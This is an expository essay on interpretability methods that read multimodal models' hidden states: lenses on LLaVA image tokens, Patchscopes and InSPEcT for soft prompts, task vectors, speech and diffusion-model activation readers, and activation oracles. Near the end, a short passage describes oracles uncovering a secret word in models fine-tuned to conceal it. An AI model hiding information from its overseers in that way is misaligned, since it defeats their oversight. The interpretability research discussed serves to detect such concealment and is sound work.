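### A lamp that is not in the picture

A LessWrong post from July 2026, *Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, describes a single informal experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 39 pictures and 13 kinds of object. The model answered "yes" 39 times out of 39 when asked "Is there a lamp in this image?" about pictures without a lamp, and just as often when there was one.

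The post uses the Jacobian lens to read the image tokens, a method Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens measures how a small change to a hidden state at one layer would change the model's final hidden states at the same and later positions. It averages this effect over many prompts into one matrix. To read a new hidden state, it applies this matrix in place of the remaining layers, then uses the model's output matrix to rank the vocabulary.

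In symbols, with $J_\ell$ as the average matrix for layer $\ell$, the reading is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h^{\ell})\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity, which changes nothing, this is the logit lens. Out of 32,000 vocabulary items, the median ranks at the image tokens were:

| Object | Median rank |
|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 |
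| Absent and not named | 430 |

Present objects ranked well above the suggested lamp in the image tokens, so the model's "yes" didn't follow from those tokens. The plain logit lens gave the same order, with medians of about 11, 282 and 3,142.

The model did much better when the question offered a choice, such as "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?" It chose correctly for 38 of the 39 pictures with the options in one order and for 37 with the order reversed. The post concludes that the model has the evidence but a bias towards "yes" overrides it.

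The either/or result shows that information about the dog influenced the answer, but not that the model detected the lamp's absence, because a strong signal for "dog" is enough to choose correctly. A yes/no question about the lamp is harder in this respect because the model has to determine whether a weak signal is weak enough to mean "no".

The 39 false answers are also unusual. In Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's tests, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B answered about 86% of POPE's yes/no questions correctly. It couldn't have done that by always saying "yes", so something about the post's prompts or pictures must have made its bias toward "yes" much stronger.

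### Can naming an object change its rank?

The post suggests that naming the lamp in the question made "lamp" more readable at the image tokens, with the names of absent objects rising from rank 430 to 111. LLaVA usually puts the image before the question, and in that order causal masking would prevent the question from affecting the image tokens.

According to the post, however, the question came before the image "in these tests". The remark appears beside the either/or results. If it also covers the rank measurements, the image tokens could attend to the word "lamp" in the question, and part of the lamp's rank could come from that word rather than from the picture.

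The two groups of absent objects may also contain different words, and some words rank higher than others whatever the picture shows. A cleaner test would compare the same word's rank in the same picture, with and without the question. Putting the image before the question would check this test, because the two ranks should then be identical.

The choice of lens can matter more in other models. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, trained a projector between a vision encoder and GLM-5.2, a frozen text model with 743 billion parameters. In a picture of a dog on grass, the Jacobian lens returned "dog" at the dog's tokens from layer 12 of 78, while the logit lens did so only from the middle layers. Because the Jacobian lens includes the average effect of the remaining layers, it may show at layer 12 what those layers usually compute from the token.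 An inspection prompt works in a similar way, so the same caution applies to both.

The averaging also needs adjusting for images. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gives image and text tokens equal weight in the average and counts only effects on text positions, where the model's predictions matter.

### From "readable" to "the model knew"

These studies all move from a reading to a claim about what the model had available. In a modest sense, the model knew that the light was red if it had this information in a form it could have used to answer the question. Getting there from a reading of "red" takes four premises:

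1. A readout returns "red" at the light's image tokens more often than it does in control runs.
2. The word comes from information about this light, and not from the list of candidates, the question or the readout itself.
3. The model's own layers can turn that information into an answer.
4. In the run that went wrong, the information could reach the positions that produce the answer while there were still enough layers left to use it.

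*Encoded but Unused* gives good evidence for the first premise, and its noise test supports the second. The attention experiment supports the third premise for the errors it corrected. The lamp experiment also supports the third premise for dogs and other objects that are present, but it gives weaker support for the second because of the question's position.

A low rank for "lamp" is not enough to support the claim that LLaVA knew there was no lamp. The tokens may encode an empty table, or they may only encode nothing about lamps. In the second case, the model would have to infer a "no" from missing evidence, and none of the readings shows that it can.

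The fourth premise often fails for famous people and places, because LLaVA sometimes recognises them too late to look up facts about them. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) also separates errors before recognition from those after it, in four VLMs. The image tokens were most informative about whether the model would recognise the subject, while the hidden states of the prompt better predicted whether it would answer correctly. A correct name decoded from an image token is therefore weak evidence that the model had everything it needed to answer.

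### Information that a readout finds and the model ignores

A general objection to the third premise is that a trained classifier can pick up any pattern that goes with the correct answer, including one that no later layer uses. Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, found what looks like a clear case. The models saw a marked shape in one image and had to pick its exact copy from four options in another. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, but a classifier applied to its activations at the position where it answers was correct 64% of the time.

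A bias towards certain answer letters could have caused the gap, much as a bias towards "yes" might explain LLaVA's answers about the lamp. The study corrected the letter scores for this using separate examples, and a gap of 21.3 percentage points remained. The classifier also didn't use labelled boxes, unlike the one in *Encoded but Unused*.

The study then either removed the directions the classifier relied on or made them two or four times as strong in the hidden state. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The information was readable, but the model apparently didn't use it at that position and layer. This evidence is limited, though, because the answers were hard to change there at all. Even pushing the state directly towards a different letter switched only 2.8% to 3.8% of the answers in this task, compared with at most 0.4% for random pushes.

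In another intervention, Zhaoning Zhang blocked 32 attention heads from carrying information from the first image to the second. Accuracy fell by 15.2 points, almost to the 25% expected from guessing, while blocking random sets of heads had much less effect. So the model did use information carried by these heads to compare the shapes, even though its answers didn't depend on the result that the classifier found.

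In a harder task, models had to match parts of different objects, such as the same ear on two animals. In three models, reading the image tokens directly was 14 to 26 points more accurate than reading the answer position, so the tokens contained matches that were missing there. Training only the selected heads, about 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. The tokens therefore held enough information for a slightly altered model to use. Before training, the model couldn't use this information well, so it would be too strong to say that it "knew" the matches, even though they were readable from the tokens.

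Some interventions answer the objection better than others. Removing the readable signal shows whether the answer depends on it at that position. Increasing attention to the object without changing the model's weights shows whether the original model could have used the evidence. Adding a signal is a weaker test because the signal may supply the answer itself. In the LessWrong experiment, swapping the directions for "dog" and "cat" at the prompt and image positions turned a Dalmatian into a "cat with black and white spots". The swap clearly affected the model's descriptions, but it doesn't explain why the model said "yes" to the lamp.

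An inspection prompt supports the third premise slightly more than a trained classifier does, because the model's own layers turn the vector into a word. But the prompt tests only one token, whereas in the original run the model had to find the traffic light among hundreds of other tokens.

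## Soft prompts and task vectors decoded through text prompts

An inspection prompt can take several vectors at once. Researchers have also used patching to study vectors that encode a task rather than an object. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors, tuned by gradient descent for one task, that goes before the input in place of written instructions. A task vector is a hidden state that the model produces at the last position after a few worked examples. Like image tokens, these vectors don't correspond to words, but the decoded text is easier to check because the researcher knows the task.

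### Training a soft prompt

To train a soft prompt for film reviews, a researcher places $n$ vectors before each review $x$ and adjusts them to raise the probability of the correct label $y$:

$$\min_{p_1,\ldots,p_n} \; -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid p_1,\ldots,p_n,\, x)$$

The model stays frozen. As with LLaVA's image tokens, the loss depends only on the answer, so nothing pushes the vectors towards real words. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that replacing each vector with the nearest vocabulary item gives gibberish, and that using this text as a prompt loses the entire performance gain. Reading the vectors one by one also assumes that each has its own meaning, but the instruction may be spread across all of them.

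### InSPEcT reads all the vectors together

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, avoid this assumption with a Patchscope called InSPEcT, which they first released in October 2024:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt alone and save the states of all $n$ vectors at layer $\ell$.
2. Write a text prompt that lists a few other tasks with their labels, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear". End it with $n$ placeholders.
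3. At layer $\ell^*$, overwrite every placeholder with the state from the same place in the row: $x_i^{\ell^*} \leftarrow p_i^{\ell}$ for $i = 1, \ldots, n$.
4. Let the model continue the list, and compare its description with the real task.

Ramati and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B-Chat, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct. The tasks were SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews), SST-5 (film reviews in five grades from negative to positive), AGNews (four news topics) and Subj (subjective or objective sentences). For each task, they trained 12 soft prompts of 7, 14, 28 or 56 vectors and saved copies throughout training. They left out TREC, which sorts questions by type of answer, because its soft prompts performed badly and gave poor descriptions.

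They scored the descriptions automatically using class rate, the share of the task's labels that appear in the text, and ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with several correct descriptions. ROUGE-1 correlated with ratings by four graduate students.

The best descriptions contained every label and reached a ROUGE-1 of 0.8 to 0.9. The model described a 14-vector soft prompt for SST-2 as "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Ramati and colleagues also list much rougher outputs as accurate, such as "://positive-negative-negative" from LLaMA3.

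Average scores rose with the soft prompt's accuracy on its task. This is also evidence that the answers did not come from the demonstrations, because weak soft prompts scored lower with the same inspection prompts. Scores rose with the number of vectors too. Ramati and colleagues suggest that longer soft prompts compress fewer features into each vector. Alternatively, patching 56 positions may simply influence the continuation more than patching seven.

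As a further control, they removed the demonstrations or replaced them with "Lorem ipsum dolor sit amet". The model still produced relevant labels, so the demonstrations can't have supplied them. However, the class rate doesn't penalise extra words. With an empty prompt, one AGNews output listed 13 topics, from "World" to "Gaming". It got a perfect class rate because it included all four correct topics, even though the other nine were wrong.

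### Shortcuts and missing labels

Ramati and colleagues also used InSPEcT to look for shortcuts in soft prompts trained on SNLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some words in SNLI appear disproportionately often with one answer, so a model can score well by relying on those words.

The researchers trained ten soft prompts, saved them across eight epochs, and asked which features were used to classify each label. Words linked to shortcut features appeared in the answers from early in training, while common and randomly chosen words became slightly rarer.

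They then checked whether the model relied on the shortcuts. For example, if one sentence follows from the other in 65% of the pairs containing "outside", and the model predicts that it does in 70%, the bias is 5 points. When a shortcut word appeared in the InSPEcT output, the model usually predicted its associated answer too often. When it didn't appear, the bias was centred on zero. A sign test gave a p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-11}$, but this probably overstates the evidence, because the 80 saved copies come from only ten training runs. Shortcut words in the output and biased predictions could also both become more common with training without one explaining the other.

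The soft prompts could produce a label that their descriptions left out, so a missing word is harder to interpret. The SST-5 descriptions often mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral", and Ramati and colleagues suggest that these soft prompts may not recognise all five grades. But for reviews labelled "terrible", soft prompts with such descriptions led the model to answer "terrible" 43.1% of the time and "bad" 50.1%.

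### A retest with mixed results

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) repeated InSPEcT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 20-vector soft prompts. They compared InSPEcT with a trained reader, a copy of the same Llama model fine-tuned on pairs of soft prompts and task descriptions to put inserted vectors into words.

The table shows results on the original five datasets. Recall is the class rate, and F1 also penalises irrelevant words.

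| Dataset | InSPEcT: recall / F1 | Trained reader: recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SST-5 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 1.00 / 0.71 |
| Subj | 1.00 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.80 |
| AGNews | 1.00 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.57 |
| TREC | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.83 / 0.62 |

This largely confirms the original result on three datasets, but InSPEcT needed a search over 1,024 pairs of source and target layers, most of which gave nonsense. The search also uses the correct labels to choose the best pair, which a researcher can't do without knowing what the vector encodes.

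InSPEcT had zero recall on a new collection of tasks, each with five closely related labels, compared with 0.80 for the trained reader on held-out tasks. For a task about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, InSPEcT returned "Identify the author of a given text: Shakespeare or Marlowe", a near-copy of one of its standard demonstrations. This result may understate what InSPEcT can do, because Kongsomjit and colleagues used a single layer pair for the whole collection. But if every task needs a different pair, the method is of little use for unknown tasks.

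The failures may occur partly because soft prompts are unlike anything the model normally processes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that inserting an outside vector can push a model's activations beyond the range it learned to handle, and nothing in training keeps soft prompts within that range. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trains a closely related vector, the embedding of a new vocabulary item. Because this item acts as a word, a user can ask about it in an ordinary sentence without patching.

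Kongsomjit and colleagues also dispute the link between accuracy and readable descriptions. Their trained reader recovered all five labels from a soft prompt with 41% accuracy, but only three from one with 93% accuracy. They suggest the weaker soft prompt may encode the right task even though the model can't carry it out well.

These examples don't refute the original finding. With five labels, guessing would score about 20%, so the soft prompt that scored 41% had learned something. A trained reader can also learn to extract information that the model's own layers don't turn into words, so the link with accuracy may hold for InSPEcT but not for trained readers.

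### Using the description as a prompt

Kongsomjit and colleagues tested descriptions by giving them to the model as instructions on 96 held-out language tasks and measuring how much its outputs overlapped with the correct ones. The soft prompts scored about 0.70 and the trained reader's descriptions 0.22. InSPEcT's descriptions retained 13% of the soft prompts' performance, or about 0.09. Only 47% of them did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, compared with 84% for the trained reader.

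This test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the description, but a low score doesn't prove that the description is wrong. On the training tasks, even the correct written instructions scored only about 0.24. Much of what a soft prompt contributes, such as the exact format of the answers, may be missing from any short description of its task.

### A task vector made from countries and capitals

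Researchers can also test a task vector by what it makes the model do. For example, a text prompt might list five countries with their capitals, then give another country and a marker where the answer belongs. At the marker, the model must combine the new country with the pattern in the examples, and its state there is the task vector.

Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, published at ICML 2025, tested whether such a vector also works on pictures. They saved the state at the marker, then ran the same VLM on a picture, such as a country's flag, followed by the marker but no examples or instructions. At the same layer, they replaced the marker's state with the saved one:

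$$h_{\text{marker}}^{\ell}(\text{flag}) \leftarrow h_{\text{marker}}^{\ell}(\text{text examples})$$

The answer counted as correct if its first token matched the first token of the capital's name. This second run doesn't use an inspection prompt, because the model isn't asked to describe the vector.

Luo and colleagues tested six tasks, each with 100 test items, including currencies, the Latin names of animals and the colours of foods. They chose one layer per model using separate examples. The table gives accuracy on capitals, with the average over all six tasks in brackets.

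| What the model received with the picture | LLaVA-1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 3% (1%) |
| Text examples in the prompt | 2% (18%) | 9% (9%) | 11% (18%) |
| Task vector from text examples | 31% (32%) | 32% (31%) | 61% (51%) |
| Image examples in the prompt | not tested | 11% (18%) | 71% (43%) |
| Task vector from image examples | not tested | 17% (20%) | 58% (31%) |

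A single task vector worked much better than the text examples it came from. When the examples stayed in the prompt, the models often described the picture or repeated the input instead of following the pattern. Patching inserts the task vector directly at the position where the answer begins.

Task vectors from text also beat image examples on average, though not for capitals in Idefics2. Despite the better average, the vector in LLaVA-1.5 did no better on baby animals and food flavours than repeating the most common answer from the examples. Capitals are a clearer test because repeating the most common answer scored zero on them.

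The task vector can also come from a text-only model. Luo and colleagues gave the text examples to Vicuna, the text model that LLaVA-1.5 is built on, and patched its task vector into LLaVA. Accuracy on capitals was 33%, about the same as with LLaVA's own vector. Vectors from written instructions also worked, and in Idefics2 a vector from "The capital city of the country:" gave 58% accuracy.

### From image examples to a text question

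Luo and colleagues also tested the reverse, patching a vector made from image examples into a text query. The averages over six tasks are again in brackets.

| Examples and query | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text examples, text query | 46% (34%) | 97% (65%) |
| Image examples, text query | 31% (25%) | 81% (42%) |
| Text examples, image query | 32% (31%) | 61% (51%) |
| Image examples, image query | 17% (20%) | 58% (31%) |

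The reverse transfer works, but text examples produce better vectors for both kinds of query. Luo and colleagues think this is because the model must identify the flag in each image example before it can work out the pattern. Recognition probably makes image queries harder too. In Idefics2, the vector from text examples scored 97% when the query named the country but 61% when it showed a picture.

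The 81% result is the closest here to decoding image information through a text prompt. However, the vector comes from a text position after the images, and the example answers were words, so a list such as "Athens, Rome, Paris" could reveal the task without the flags. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) gives some reason to suspect this. When it removed the images from captioning examples, LLaVA models and one version of InstructBLIP did better, which suggests they learn mostly from the text. The base version of Idefics2 did worse, though the study attributes this to the unfamiliar prompt format. Repeating the transfer with shuffled or blank flags would show how much the pictures contribute.

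### What the task vector encodes at each layer

To see how the state at the marker develops, Luo and colleagues applied the logit lens in Idefics2, without any patching. In the country-capital task, the readings changed in three phases:

- In roughly the first 50% of layers, the top word was "auf", which in this model corresponds to the colon at the marker.
- In the next 40%, it was a word related to the task, such as "headquarters".
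- In the last 10%, it was a city, such as "Rome".

Text and image examples followed the same sequence. The proportions come from comparing only three words (the marker, the name of the task and the correct answer), so they don't show when each became the top word in the whole vocabulary. At layer 18 of 32, "headquarters" ranked first for both kinds of examples, followed by words such as "cities". The lens output is a useful hint, but someone who didn't know the task might guess that it was about companies.

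These phases help explain why patching worked best near the middle layers of LLaVA and Idefics2. An early state doesn't yet encode the task, while a late one already contains the answer for the country in the source prompt. If the source prompt were about Italy, patching its late state into a run on the Greek flag would favour "Rome".

The image-based vectors gave noisier readings. For food flavours, the top words after text examples included "flavor" and "taste", but after image examples they included "yes", "anger" and "vegetables". An InSPEcT-style prompt with one placeholder might return a clearer description.

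### Applying these methods to image tokens

Image tokens may not transfer as well as task vectors. Luo and colleagues found that, at the same middle layer of Idefics2, task vectors grouped mainly by task, while the states of the example images and words stayed separate. A task vector is also located where the model is about to answer, so it directly affects the next word.

In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) measured this difference in Idefics2 on a flower classification task. Before training, the final token and the words introducing the answer accounted for 76% of the gradient, while the image tokens had almost none. Small changes to a single image token therefore had little direct effect on the answer, even though the image tokens together supplied the picture.

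This makes InSPEcT's use of several placeholders a better model for image tokens. A researcher could patch all the tokens covering an object in their original order, so that later placeholders could combine information from earlier ones, as the tokens do in the VLM. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also suggest that patching several tokens at once might reduce placeholder contamination. The drawback is that a word in the output can no longer be traced to one token, though leaving out placeholders one at a time would show which ones matter.

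Soft prompts and task vectors also have a known correct answer, whereas a person or another model has to judge whether a description fits an image token. Researchers could score image token decoding exactly by using a question whose answer isn't visible in the image. For example, they could patch the tokens over a Greek flag into the placeholders of "The capital of x x x is", with one x for each token, and check for "Athens". Tokens from a French flag should then produce "Paris", which would show that the prompt doesn't favor "Athens" regardless of the tokens.

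A flag filling a tenth of the picture would cover about 58 of LLaVA's 576 image tokens, close to the 56 vectors in the longest soft prompts that InSPEcT decoded. If the answer changed with the flag, the tokens would contain enough information to identify the country. But as with any Patchscope, the model might recognise the country only during the second run.

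## Speech and image-generation activations put into words

Spoken language models process recordings much as VLMs process images. A speech encoder turns the recording into vectors, and an adapter, like a VLM's projector, converts them into vectors the language model can use. As with a task vector, a researcher can check the text decoded from a speech vector exactly, because a transcript gives the word spoken in each stretch of sound.

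### Meaning or sound at the language model's input

Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, read the adapter's output in SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal-Instruct. They used a version of the embedding lens that first subtracts the average word vector $m$ from both sides:

$$\cos(q - m,\; e_w - m)$$

Here $q$ is a speech vector and $e_w$ is a word vector. The subtraction removes the component that all word vectors share, which would otherwise influence every similarity.

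A spoken word usually spans several speech vectors, each covering between 40 and 340 milliseconds depending on the model. For 1,000 recordings in each of 12 languages, the researchers compared the nearest vocabulary items with the transcript and put each spoken word into the first category that fitted:

1. *Transcription*: one of the items is the spoken word.
2. *Translation*: one of the items is a translation of it.
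3. *Related meaning*: one of the items is close to it in a separate set of word embeddings.
4. *Transliteration*: the items contain about half of its sounds, in the right order.

In one French sentence meaning "he died in Osaka on Tuesday", the reading for "mort" was its English translation, "died". The reading for "mardi" (Tuesday) was "Sunday", which is the wrong day but counts as related in meaning.

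Most of the nearest items were English, whatever language the speaker used. In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, the readings often matched the meaning of the speech, even in languages missing from their instruction tuning. In Phi-4, they more often matched the sound. For example, the French word "mari" (husband) gave "aris" and "ari".

Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the speech encoder causes this difference. SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use encoders from Whisper, which learned to transcribe speech and translate it into English, while Phi-4's encoder learned only to transcribe it. This is plausible, but the three models differ in many other ways.

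The method could account for at most half of the words, and the study gives no chance baseline. The transliteration test is the easiest to pass by chance, especially in Qwen2-Audio, where nine items cover the short word "vivez". But the order of the tests favours meaning over sound, so that order can't explain why sound dominates in Phi-4.

The researchers also trained linear classifiers to recognise words and measured how well the similarity between averaged sentence vectors matched human judgments of how similar the sentences were in meaning. Each cell gives the encoder's result, then the adapter's.

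| Model | Words recognised | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 78.3% / 69.7% | 0.09 / 0.13 |
| SALMONN | 52.9% / 38.8% | 0.47 / 0.63 |
| Phi-4 | 12.3% / 32.3% | 0.21 / 0.54 |

Phi-4's adapter output matched human judgments of meaning far better than Qwen2-Audio's, although the nearest items to Phi-4's output mostly reflected sound. Some of this match may arise because sentences with similar meanings often share words. Still, it suggests that Phi-4's vectors contain information about meaning that the embedding lens misses but an inspection prompt might recover.

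### Spoken words become readable in the middle layers

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, followed speech through the layers of a different kind of model, which converts sound into a fixed set of codes and treats them as extra vocabulary items. The training data includes sentences that switch between text and speech codes, such as one with "the monkey climbed" as text, then speech codes, then "tree" as text. The models learn only to predict the next item.

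In a model built on Llama-3.2-3B, the logit lens gave most of the probability to speech codes in layers 0 to 2, then to text until about layer 25, and to speech codes again in the last few layers. To check whether the text matched the speech, Sternberg and colleagues used 282 short spoken prompts such as "The capital of France is". They counted a word as recovered if it was among the top ten candidates at any of its positions in any layer. The logit lens recovered 61.9% of the words, a version of LatentLens 68.1%, and trained linear classifiers 87.7%.

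Luck doesn't explain most of the matches. Each word had many chances to match, since any position and any layer counted, but other words of similar frequency did much worse when scored the same way. In natural recordings, the logit lens did better (71.7%) and the LatentLens version did worse (40.3%).

The next-word objective makes some of these results less surprising. When a sentence switches from speech to text, the model has to predict a text word from speech, so it helps to represent the next word as text. At the end of the spoken phrase "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the logit lens found "London", which the speaker never said. Nothing in the training requires the model to represent the word just spoken as text, yet current words were easier to recover than next ones.

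The effect depends on training, as it does for image tokens. When Sternberg and colleagues started from a pretrained text model and interleaved a third of the training data, the logit lens recovered 48.8% of the current words. It recovered 3.8% without interleaved data, and 2.2% with interleaved data but no pretrained text model. More interleaving didn't always help, since a share of five sixths gave only 2.7%.

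These two studies use lenses and classifiers rather than inspection prompts. Speech would be a good test of such a prompt, because a researcher could patch the hidden states for one spoken word into the prompt and check the continuation against the transcript.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. To train one, researchers take a compressed version of a picture, $z_0$, and mix it with noise $\epsilon$:

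$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

A network then learns to predict the noise from $z_t$ and a text prompt (some models predict a closely related quantity). To make a picture, the model starts with pure noise and uses the network's prediction at each step to produce a slightly cleaner version. A decoder turns the last version into pixels. Subtracting all the predicted noise $\hat{\epsilon}$ at once gives a preview of the final picture, $\hat{z}_0 = (z_t - \sigma_t \hat{\epsilon})/\alpha_t$. This preview is usually blurry at early steps.

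### A reader for image-generation activations

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about a picture while a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, was still generating it. This is a trained reader, like the one for soft prompts, but it takes its vectors from another kind of network. It works as follows:

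1. Save the diffusion model's vectors for all 1,024 image patches after one of its 24 blocks, at one of its 28 steps.
2. Pass them through a trained projection module, which shrinks the 32 × 32 grid to 8 × 8 and converts the resulting 64 vectors to the reader's width.
3. Write a prompt with the block number, the noise level, 64 question marks as placeholders, and a question.
4. Replace the input vector of each placeholder with one of the 64 vectors, rescaled to the same length.
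5. Let the reader, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write the answer.

Step 4 rescales the vectors in the same way as the untrained procedure. Since all the placeholders are question marks, all 64 inserted vectors have the same length. Each vector combines at least 16 patches, so an answer can't be traced to a single patch.

For training, Yamamoto and colleagues generated one picture for each of 500,000 prompts. Another language model wrote about five questions and answers per picture, or 2.5 million in total. They come in two types:

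- *PromptQA* asks about something the prompt specifies. If the prompt describes a person repairing a bicycle, the question might be "What is the person repairing?"
- *ImplicitQA* asks about something the prompt leaves open. For the prompt "capital letter a", the question might be what colour the letter is.

Training adjusted the projection module and a small set of weights added to the language model, using a loss on the answers alone. The first 1,000 updates changed only the projection module, because its outputs were still meaningless then and the language model might otherwise have learned to ignore the placeholders.

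### How much the activations add

The table shows accuracy at step 6 of 28 on pictures from 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions of each type. "Shuffled" means the reader received activations from a different picture. The VLM, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, answered from the blurry preview at the same step.

| Question type | No activations | Shuffled | VLM with preview | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
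| PromptQA | 12.2% | 22.2% | 24.0% | 55.3% |
| ImplicitQA | 35.9% | 37.5% | 43.5% | 66.6% |

The reader is more accurate on ImplicitQA because its questions are easier to guess, not because unspecified details are easier to read from the activations. Compared with shuffled activations, the correct ones raise accuracy by 33.1 points on PromptQA and 29.1 on ImplicitQA. One likely reason ImplicitQA is easier to guess is that the researchers removed PromptQA questions that another model could guess with at least medium confidence, but removed ImplicitQA questions only if that model's confidence was high.

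The shuffled baseline is the better of the two controls. The other control gives the reader no activations, a kind of input that was absent from its training, which could make its answers less accurate than good guesses.

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the final picture before it becomes visible in the preview. The large gap between the reader and the VLM supports this, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The reader was trained on 2.5 million questions about this diffusion model's pictures, while the VLM had no special training on blurry previews.

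The activations also contain information from the prompt, which the VLM didn't see. To check whether this explained the gap, the researchers gave the VLM the prompt along with the preview, and separately gave the prompt to an ordinary Llama model. Both then scored about 80% to 90% on PromptQA, but the reader still did better on ImplicitQA.

A more basic problem is that training can still reward answers about details the activations don't encode. Suppose the activations encode only that the picture shows a doctor. If doctors in the training pictures usually wear white coats, training rewards answering "a white coat" to a question about clothing. Shuffled activations don't control for this because shuffling also removes the information that the picture shows a doctor. The extra baselines don't fully control for it either, since neither baseline model learned what this diffusion model usually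 draws.

A stricter test would generate several pictures from the same prompt with different starting noise. If one letter A turned out green and another red, the reader could get both colors right only by using information specific to each picture. The training set can't be used for this test because it has only one picture per prompt.

### Dependence on the step and the layer

The researchers trained a separate reader for steps 6, 13 and 21. Accuracy stayed about the same on PromptQA but tended to rise on ImplicitQA at later steps. The gains were small for object position, lighting and viewpoint, which suggests that these are settled early. The gains were large for texture, clothing, colour and exact object type. Colour improved mostly between steps 6 and 13, and the number of objects mostly between steps 13 and 21.

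Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a low score at an early step may mean either that the information is absent or that the reader cannot extract it. The readers were less accurate at steps far from the one they were trained on, so a reader can fail because the activations have an unfamiliar form.

The effect of the layer is less clear. Each reader was trained on activations from blocks 8, 14 and 20, but the reported accuracies aren't broken down by block, so they can't show whether early blocks are as readable as late ones, which is one of the main questions about image tokens in VLMs.

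Yamamoto and colleagues also describe a parallel study by Dahary and colleagues, who trained a reader on the diffusion model's text positions instead. At early steps, these positions also contained substantial information about the final picture. In VLMs, the positions of a question's words similarly come to contain information about the picture.

### Changing the picture through the reader

The researchers tested whether the reader relies on signals that matter to the diffusion model. They chose a target answer, such as "Pencil" instead of "Photography", and trained a small addition to the diffusion model until the reader preferred that answer. If the reader had learned only accidental patterns, this training should not have produced pencil sketches.

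Across eight attributes, such as watercolour style and rain, the reader gave the desired result in 40.6% of pictures under the strictest limit on how much the picture could change. Concept Sliders, an existing method, achieved 16.8%, and using the VLM in place of the reader achieved 16.4%. Under the loosest limit, the gap narrowed, with the reader at 81.2% and Concept Sliders at 75.8%.

This is good evidence that the reader uses directions that affect the picture. But most of the attributes describe the whole picture, so the evidence is weaker for answers about a single object, such as the colour of a hat.

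### A reader of this kind resembles a VLM

The diffusion reader is built in nearly the same way as LLaVA, but with a diffusion model in place of CLIP, so LLaVA could also count as a trained reader for CLIP's vectors.

LLaVA sometimes reports a fork that isn't in the picture because forks often lie beside plates, and a trained reader can make the same kind of mistake about the vectors it receives. LLaVA already answers questions about complete sets of image tokens at the input, so a useful reader for a VLM's image tokens would have to be trained on single tokens or small groups taken from different layers. It would also need controls, such as tokens from another picture.

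### Activation oracles and untrained prompts

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, aimed for a reader that answers any question about a text model's hidden states. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. A prompt might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each inserted vector. After the second layer, each vector $v_i$ joins the placeholder's state $h_i$:

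$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The inserted vector has the same length as $h_i$, the placeholder's activation, and is added to it. If the two are perpendicular, their sum lies 45 degrees from each, so the placeholder contributes as much as the inserted vector. With a model that hasn't been trained for this task, the placeholder could severely contaminate the output, but an oracle can learn to discount it. Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because replacement made the activations grow too large during training.

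The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and requests for the words before or after the ones that produced the vectors. Adding more kinds of training data usually improved results on new tasks.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a Patchscope as an oracle without the training. Without that training, a model can only continue a pattern in the prompt, so the researcher has to find demonstrations and layers that work. An oracle can answer a direct question about several vectors at once, and the vectors can come from any of the depths used in training.

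In tests on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which used the logit lens. Another task was to find the effects of fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice and similar data. The oracle did as well as a method that combined Patchscopes with other tools and needed separate tuning for each task.

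Neither result isolates the effect of training, because the rival methods differ from the oracle in other ways. The soft-prompt experiments come closer to isolating it. In those experiments, the trained reader did far better on new tasks, but the untrained prompt was limited to one pair of layers.

Training also makes an answer harder to interpret. With an untrained prompt, a guess can come from the model's general knowledge or from the demonstrations. A trained reader can also guess from what usually occurred together in its training data. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that trained readers can also fail to report a concept that is present in the activations.

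### Three readouts of the same state

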